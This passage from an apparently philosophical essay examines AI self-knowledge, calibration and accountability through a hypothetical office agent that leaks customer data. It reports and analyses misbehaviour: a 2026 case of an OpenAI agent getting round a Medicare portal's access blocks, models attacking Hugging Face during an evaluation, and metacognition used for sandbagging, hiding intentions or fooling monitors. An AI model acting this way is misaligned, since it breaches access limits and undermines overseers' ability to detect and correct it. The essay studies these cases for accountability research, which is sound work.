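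One of the measures they suggest is less useful than they think. They describe the F1 score as a system's confidence in a particular prediction, but it measures performance on a whole set of test cases. It is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the cases the system flags that are real and R is the share of real cases that it flags. If both are 0.8, the F1 score is 0.8 for every family the screener looks at, so it can't tell her which scores to doubt, any more than agent A's 90 per cent could. Their proposal works better with the probabilities that many programs, including this one, can calculate for each case.

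A published commentary objects that even good scores have limits because every task is new to some extent. A system may do worse in use than in testing because its data is out of date or underrepresents some groups, or because someone has designed an input to fool it. The choice of which scores to report can also be biased. The problem is greater for language models, which people use for so many purposes that nobody can test them all. A benchmark result is weak evidence of whether the office agent will correctly handle an unusual request from a supplier. The commentary concludes that morally trustworthy AI, if anyone could build it, might still help fill these gaps.

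This is a good objection to the claim that reliability scores are enough, but it is a weaker argument for moral trust. An agent that cared about privacy might still fail to recognise an unusual file as a customer record. Dorsch and Deroy answer that nobody should use a system for tasks it hasn't been trained on. That is sensible advice for a program that assesses child abuse reports, but companies use general-purpose agents largely because they can't list every task in advance.

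### Problems with no track record

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI needs a wider kind of metacognition for unfamiliar situations. Calibrated confidence works best when the possible outcomes are known and similar cases have come up before. But sometimes nobody can list the outcomes or assign them probabilities, the situation keeps changing, or the options serve values that can't be put on a single scale.

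They think people handle such problems by managing several strategies at once. In their example, a leading heart specialist called Daphne consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Trusting her own judgment and deferring to someone better informed are both usually good strategies. To choose between them, she has to recognise what she doesn't know and work out whether her colleague's knowledge applies to this patient.

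Johnson and colleagues divide this kind of management into three jobs: seeking the information that the agent's strategies need, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether the result is plausible. The office agent might have habits of answering suppliers quickly and of confirming unusual requests. If a supplier asks for a list of customers who bought a faulty heater, both habits apply. Even if the agent is 85 per cent confident that the request is genuine, it has to consider who a delay could hurt, whether the supplier could send a warning through the company instead, and who has the authority to decide.

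Their case rests mainly on an analogy with human wisdom, so it doesn't show that an AI system with these abilities would be more reliable. They also accept that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure these abilities. They suggest, among other things, that a system pause whenever its confidence falls below a threshold set using earlier data. But that threshold may be wrong in a new kind of situation, which is the same problem that limits reliability scores.

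Dorsch and Deroy's view is largely compatible with that of Johnson and colleagues because the two concern different systems. Tested probabilities can be enough for a program that scores one kind of case, but an agent with a mailbox and an open-ended job will sometimes have to recognise that its tested probabilities don't apply.

### What the agent can add to outside measurement

The company can learn a lot from its records without asking the agent anything. They might show that the agent gets 97 per cent of address lookups right but only 70 per cent of contract summaries, in which case the company could have someone check every summary. The agent's self-knowledge becomes useful if the agent can tell which summaries are wrong. The company could test this by counting the errors it catches using task type, task length and a second model's judgment, then seeing whether it catches more when it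 adds the agent's confidence. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that the gain may be small, since another model's hidden states usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did.

A signal from inside the agent could be especially valuable in a new situation, where there are no records of similar cases, but such signals seem to be least dependable there. Liu and colleagues report that models are particularly bad at predicting a task's difficulty when the task is hard or unlike their training data. Even when a model's internal activity contains useful information, the model often fails to adjust its behaviour accordingly. Other researchers trained a probe to read such information and used it to improve decisions about when a model should use a tool. The improvement came from an outside program, so an engineer could make an agent more reliable this way without giving it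 any self-knowledge.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to benefit from noticing its own errors. Suppose that an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 per cent of the time, that errors are independent, and that any unrepaired error spoils the result. It will complete the task correctly about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If it notices and repairs half of its errors as they happen, its success rate rises to 99.5 per cent per step and about 78 per cent for the whole task. A reviewer who sees only the final result can reject a bad one, but by then the agent may have sent forty emails based on a mistake in step three. An outside monitor could check every step instead, but this would take more resources.

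There is little evidence that models monitor themselves this well over long tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell how long its own reasoning was, but smaller models trained on its output had reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were. In multi-turn debates, models became more certain as they went on, and both sides could be highly confident of winning. Models are also poor at deciding whether to keep working on a problem or move on. Because models predict their own behaviour poorly across many situations, an agent can't make up for these weaknesses by forecasting its conduct before it starts.

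Knowing when to stop and ask requires more than detecting doubt. In the Delegate Game, a model had to judge its own chance of being right, judge its teammate's, and act on the comparison. Ackerman found that nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but some still preferred to answer the questions themselves. If the office agent does the same, the company may need to make it more willing to hand over work rather than improve its self-knowledge. But the agent could also become too willing. If it asks about every email, it will make few mistakes but save nobody any time.

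An agent should sometimes stop even when it is sure of the facts, because it may not be allowed to act on them. It may be 99 per cent sure that an address belongs to the print shop and that the attached spreadsheet is accurate, but sending the file would still break the rule about customer records. To know whether it is allowed to act, the agent needs normative self-knowledge, which the company should measure separately by testing how often the agent stops at actions it has no permission to take.

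### Convincing mistakes and deliberate ones

A wrong self-report can do more harm than no self-report. If agent B began to say "99 per cent" for every task, the company would stop checking the 200 doubtful ones, and uncaught errors would rise from 8 to 100. Explanations carry a similar risk. Lee and colleagues cite research in which an AI system's explanations made people trust its advice more without making their decisions more accurate. In Ackerman's study, Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered reasons for answering or delegating that were often inconsistent with one another, so someone who read only one might not notice a problem.

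Training models to confess their mistakes could reduce this problem, but confessions can also be wrong. The company can therefore regularly check some of the tasks that the agent says it is sure about. If it checks only the doubtful ones, it will never find out that the agent has become overconfident about the others.

Accurate self-knowledge could also help an agent deceive people. In a 2026 conference poster on the same study, Ackerman warns that metacognition can help an agent hide its intentions. In the study's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To be sure of changing its answer, a model has to predict what it would normally say and avoid it. A model could use the same ability to fail a safety test on purpose or to avoid an answer that would reveal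 its plans.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. For comparison, Ackerman therefore told them that their earlier answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. The score was

(c − n) / (1 − n),

where c is how often the model changed its answer after being told it was wrong, and n is how often it did so after being told it was lost. A perfect score is 1, and the best models reached about half of that. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better in ways that Ackerman couldn't explain by guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding randomness on both sets of multiple-choice questions. None of this shows that the models were trying to deceive anyone, since they were following instructions.

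Reading a model's internal activity offers some, but perhaps not complete, protection against false reports. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models could change their own internal activity when asked to, but only a small part of it. A monitor that reads many signals should therefore be harder to fool than a single probe. The company can also compare the agent's reports with records that the agent can't edit, such as the mail server's log.

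## Could such an agent be held accountable?

Suppose the company confirms from the mail server's log that the office agent emailed the spreadsheet of birthdays to the print shop, and a customer on the list complains. The agent admits the breach and apologizes. The company still has to decide who owes the customer an explanation, who should face any penalty and who has to put things right. These are different questions, because people use "responsible" in at least three senses.

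### Three senses of responsibility

An act is attributable to an agent if it comes from the agent's own decisions or dispositions. If the office agent chose to attach the spreadsheet, the leak is attributable to it. If it sent only the card design and the mail program added an old message containing the spreadsheet, the leak isn't attributable to the agent, even though its name is on the email.

An agent is answerable for an act if it can give its reasons, and defend or withdraw them when someone challenges them. The office agent might explain that the print shop needed the birthdays by Friday. If an employee objects that the office could have printed the names itself, the agent must be able to consider the objection.

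An agent is accountable if people can fittingly blame it, sanction it and require it to make amends. Being able to explain its actions isn't enough. A seven-year-old who breaks a neighbour's window can often explain why he threw the ball, but his parents pay for the glass. A person can also be accountable for something she didn't do herself. An editor, for example, may have to apologise for a reporter's false accusation.

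| Sense | Question about the spreadsheet | Role of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Did the email come from the agent's own decision? | Not required, though the agent's report may help others find out |
| Answerability | Can the agent give its actual reasons and reconsider them? | Essential, since otherwise the agent can only guess at its reasons |
| Accountability | Is it fitting to blame the agent, sanction it or demand amends? | Probably required, but not enough |

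Self-knowledge therefore serves answerability most directly. The manager who unknowingly passes over women for promotion acts on his own dispositions, so his decisions are attributable to him. Bilgrami would add that we can't rightly resent someone who doesn't know what he is acting on, which would make self-knowledge a condition of accountability too. But the boy's knowledge of why he threw the ball doesn't make him liable for the window.

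### What answering for an act involves

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) argues that to answer for its beliefs, a subject has to guide itself by the norms of a practice, commit itself to claims about what is so, and keep those commitments over time. It also has to notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, revise them when they prove mistaken, and explain all this to others when asked. His example is someone who sees a food truck close its window in the rain and judges that it has shut for the day. If the sky clears and the window opens again, she should take the judgement back.

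Suppose the office agent tells an employee on Monday that a list of birthdays isn't a customer record. Unless a program saves that claim, the agent will have nothing to defend or withdraw on Tuesday. Rousse also distinguishes revising a claim because it was wrong from producing different output because new text has come in. If the employee says, "That was a customer record," and the agent replies, "You're right, I'm sorry," the agent may have recognised its mistake or may just have deferred to her.

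She could find out more by disputing something the agent got right, because an agent that gives up true claims as easily as false ones isn't responding to the facts. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes how GPT-3, told that 3 + 3 is 7, might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 stood by its answer of 6.

Giving the real reasons is harder. An agent with an explicit monitor could read them from its log, but a language model might give a plausible reason that didn't influence what it did, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. If so, it could discuss its reasons at length without answering for the act.

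### Accountability as a place in a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no improvement in a model's self-reports would make it accountable. Brandom describes conversation as a game in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. Fenoglio thinks that when a person uses a language model, only the person does this. She decides whether the output is correct, people are responsible for any use of it, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. On his view, to undertake a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and must bear the consequences if they stop accepting what she says.

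Fenoglio accepts that experiments on introspection and learned habits have found real links between models' internal states and their reports. He denies that these links bear on accountability, which he regards as a position rather than an ability. An exam can't show that someone is a judge, however well she knows the law, because that depends on whether anyone has appointed her. Similarly, he holds that no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it has the standing to make commitments, however capable the model becomes.

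On this view, when the office agent breaks a promise, the company can call what the agent said false, but it can't attribute the failure to the agent. The agent's apology is text that the customer may or may not find helpful. Restricting the agent's access to email is a way of controlling a product, and the people who built or deployed it have to make any amends.

The comparison with a judge also suggests a limit to the argument. People become judges because others give them that standing, so perhaps people could give an artificial agent standing too. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this. He rules out only a machine acquiring standing through its own abilities.

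The company could provide some parts of such an institution by recording the agent's undertakings, allowing customers to challenge them, and withdrawing the agent's permissions when it breaks them. For Fenoglio, the agent would also have to assess other people's claims, just as they assess its own. The models in Wynn and colleagues' experiment refused to answer a newcomer that broke their house rule, which looks a little like assessment. But in discussing a similar finding, that groups of models develop conventions, Fenoglio argues that these conventions count as norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms.

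Because he deliberately excludes behavioural evidence, no experiment could refute his account. The account also doesn't help an institution decide which agents, if any, should have standing. We don't appoint judges at random, and an institution that admitted artificial agents would want to know what they could do.

### Conditions that an agent could meet

Fleig-Goldstein notes that we repair a broken thermostat and don't condemn it. He proposes, as a condition researchers could test, that an agent is open to blame for breaking a norm only if its commitment to that norm is strong enough. An agent with no commitment to the norm merely conforms when it follows it and is incompetent when it breaks it.

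He argues that a system is committed to a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal as well as it can when its constraints change. He calls this capacity meta-reflection. A constraint is any fact about the system that makes the goal harder to achieve, such as hunger, a small memory or a misleading sentence in a model's prompt. Researchers would test for this capacity by adding or removing constraints and checking whether the system switched to the best method available.

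His main example is veganism. One vegan eats meat when she is hungry and a restaurant has nothing else, another holds out until he is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three have a commitment, but its strength differs. If B(x) is the set of constraints under which x fails to keep performing as well as it could, x has a stronger commitment than y when

B(x) ⊂ B(y),

which means that everything that defeats x also defeats y, and something else defeats y too. Suppose office agent A releases customer records only to people posing as auditors, and agent B releases them to false auditors and also when a deadline is close. Agent A has the stronger commitment. If agent C fails only when a deadline is close, nobody can rank it against agent A, because neither set contains the other.

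Fleig-Goldstein thinks current language models have real but weak commitments. For example, someone asks an image model for a room with no elephant, gets a room with an elephant, and complains. The model apologises and draws another elephant. One wrong picture would be a mistake, but repeatedly failing to use the correction suggests the model can't do better.

An agent's different failures call for different responses. If a driver misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously, a police officer might let her off. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a fine. If she drives drunk again and again, she should lose her licence. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that these differences depend mainly on whether the person could improve. We excuse limits that she couldn't reasonably overcome, blame her for those she could, and exclude her from driving if she can't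 improve enough to be safe.

Suppose a conversation with the office agent grows so long that the model no longer makes proper use of the privacy rule at its start. Under this test, we should excuse the agent because it can't redesign its own memory. But the developer might have built a model that handles long texts better, and the company could have ended the conversation sooner. The limit that excuses the agent is therefore a reason to look at what the developer and the company did. The same will be true of many of a model's faults, because permanently correcting them usually means changing weights that the agent doesn't control.

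The test may also detect persistence more reliably than acceptance of a norm. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that fetched its own bread would have a weak commitment to making toast, and perhaps even that a stream has one to running downhill, though he wouldn't hold either responsible. Bilgrami, whose idea of commitment he adopts, requires readiness to accept criticism, which a stream can't have. The office agent might also keep records inside the company only because it expects someone to check. The company could test for this by convincing the agent that nobody was checking and seeing whether it still kept the records.

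Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, asks the wider question of when an AI system would be a person. He proposes three necessary conditions: agency, mindreading that the system can use to communicate, and self-awareness. Self-awareness includes knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection and self-reflection. He uses "self-reflection" to mean evaluating oneself and one's aims, and bringing oneself to change.

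The office agent would show self-reflection if it recognised that it had been putting speed above customers' privacy, judged this to be wrong, and changed its priorities. Accountability seems to need this ability more than the others, because an agent that apologises without it is promising a change it can't make. Ward found mixed evidence for the other parts of self-awareness but knew of no test of self-reflection in AI systems. The later experiments on confessions and self-prediction test how well models describe their conduct, not whether they revise their aims as a result.

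Ward thinks that a body or a lasting identity may also matter for personhood, so even a system that met all his conditions might not be a person. Personhood also wouldn't settle whether the system could be held accountable. A small child is a person, but we don't hold her accountable as we would an adult. Ward notes that the law can treat a corporation as a person, and a customer can get compensation from a corporation because it owns property. If the law made the office agent a person but gave it no property, the customer could win a case against it and receive nothing.

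### Would developers want an accountable agent?

Some philosophers argue that the main obstacle is political rather than technical. They think that human mindreading and metacognition both depend on normative attitudes, which means treating thoughts and actions as correct or incorrect and regulating oneself and others accordingly. When we say that Ana believes the supplier is reliable, for instance, we may be justifying her order as well as predicting it. On this view, language models fall short of people in both areas because they lack these attitudes. These philosophers argue that developers haven't supplied them because companies want tools, and a system with such attitudes would be entitled to something close to the status of a person.

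A company might understandably hesitate to give its office agent normative attitudes. It wants the agent to follow the privacy rule, but an agent with such attitudes might also tell a manager that his instructions were wrong and expect him to justify them. The company might then owe the agent a fair hearing before changing its weights. Ward warns that if AI systems are persons, it may be unethical to control them or align them with our own aims, and Dorsch fears that caring for such agents would take care away from humans and animals.

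But even if developers have a motive for leaving normative attitudes out, it doesn't follow that they could have put them in. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' study kept copying pointless habits although the researchers tried to prevent it. OpenAI has also trained models to assess their own answers against norms, apparently without giving them any new status. A defender could reply that assessing an answer on request falls short of a normative attitude, because it needn't lead the model to correct itself. If so, the claim that developers could easily supply what is missing still needs evidence.

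### Sanction, apology and amends

If the company decided to sanction the office agent, it could take away its access to email, retrain it or replace it. Any of these might protect customers. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that severe sanctions, even on people, should serve to exclude those who have proved incompetent, not as retribution. Withdrawing the agent's email access fits this idea well. But if punishment has to be bad for the offender, withdrawing access is a punishment only if losing it is bad for the agent, and we can't tell that from the agent's behaviour. Retraining is closer to repair. It is also unclear what the company would be sanctioning, since the agent's "I" could refer to the weights, the system in one conversation or a character.

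Sanctions could also make the agent's admissions less honest. OpenAI's confession training doesn't penalise a model for admitting a breach, but if the company retrained the agent after every confession, the agent might learn to stop confessing. The company could avoid this by sanctioning only breaches it finds in other ways, such as by reading the mail log, but it might not know where to look without the confession.

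For McGeer, an apology recommits the offender to the norm only if it is sincere, but a developer can easily train a model to say sorry all the time. According to Fleig-Goldstein, models often respond to a serious mistake by praising the user's excellent observation, as though she had added something to the discussion. He thinks that an agent needs to recognise which errors call for an apology, and that its later conduct is better evidence of its commitment than its words.

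An agent's apology may mislead people in the same way as a dog's guilty look, which Fleig-Goldstein discusses when he asks whether dogs are moral agents. Studies have found that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong, but owners often think the look means that the dog knows it has misbehaved. The company could run a similar test on the office agent by accusing it of leaks that never happened. The agent might confess to some of them, since OpenAI's confessing model also admitted to some faults it hadn't committed.

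The agent could do much of the practical work of making amends. It could find out which customers were on the spreadsheet, draft a letter to them and ask the print shop to delete the file. But the company would pay any compensation, and customers would have little reason to rely on a promise in the letter unless the company backed it.

### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows who currently answers for an agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal refused it some information, but Australian ministers said the agent then found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent opened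 both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information consisted of things like aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing other incidents. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology.

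The break-in seems attributable to the agent, since none of the reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI told it to get round the blocks. But the committee also wanted to know why the company had taken so long to tell anyone. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical staff. Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge couldn't have answered for that delay, because it wasn't the agent's decision.

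The remedies also had to come from the company. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. He said the company monitored models in real time during training and tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. As evidence of the change, he told the committee that OpenAI had informed the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. If an apology depends on what the offender does next, this gives the company's apology some early support.

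The agent's conduct also raises a difficulty for Fleig-Goldstein's test. When the direct route failed, the agent tried another, and he treats this kind of adaptability as a sign of commitment. If the agent was committed to anything, it was to finding the statistics. Its commitment to staying out of places where it had no permission was weak or absent. Researchers would need to vary the obstacles to establish either point, but the episode shows that an agent can be persistent about its task while being careless about a norm.

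Fenoglio discusses a similar case, in which OpenAI's models attacked the technology company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He argues that accountability stayed with people, although the models acted faster than anyone could supervise, because people set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions detected the breach and answered for it. The Medicare breach fits this description less neatly. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Fenoglio may be right about who should answer for an agent, but they can be held accountable for a breach only if someone detects it.

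The hearing didn't settle who was legally liable. The government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law, and whether to require companies to report security incidents involving AI. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement.

### An agent's contrition and an agent's evidence

Fenoglio warns that blaming the AI is convenient because it makes human decisions look like the machine's. After the Medicare breach became public, a spokesperson for OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". This may well be true, but it leaves out who gave the agent its task and internet access. Kwon later accepted the company's responsibility in public.

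An apology from the agent itself could shift blame more effectively. A customer who receives a fluent apology letter from the office agent may feel that the guilty party has admitted fault, and may then never ask why the company let an agent email spreadsheets without anyone checking them. Fenoglio supports this prediction with a conceptual argument, not experiments, but it is plausible enough to justify putting a manager's name on the letter instead of the agent's.

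The company would still lose useful information by ignoring what the agent says. If the agent in the Medicare case had reported the blocks and what it did about them, OpenAI might have learned of the breach in June instead of August. According to Information Age, the company now spends more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It could use reliable reports from the agents to decide where to look first. Such reports could also reveal the company's own mistakes, such as instructions that didn't cover what to do when a website refused access.

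Fleig-Goldstein points out that an AI's statements about its commitments are weak evidence of what those commitments are. A robot might say it is committed to protecting people when it is committed to harming them. Investigators should therefore treat an agent's account like that of a witness who may be mistaken or coached, and check it against records. Coaching is a real danger because the developer trains the agent and has an interest in what the agent says about the developer.

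Outside investigators would need access to the agent, its instructions and its logs, not just a statement the company chose to publish. They could then rerun the task in a copy of the portal, with and without a rule about what to do when a site refuses access. If the agent respected the refusal only when it had the rule, the people who wrote its instructions would have left out a rule it needed. If it got around the refusal either way, the investigators would have to look at how the developer trained it and why anyone connected it to the internet.
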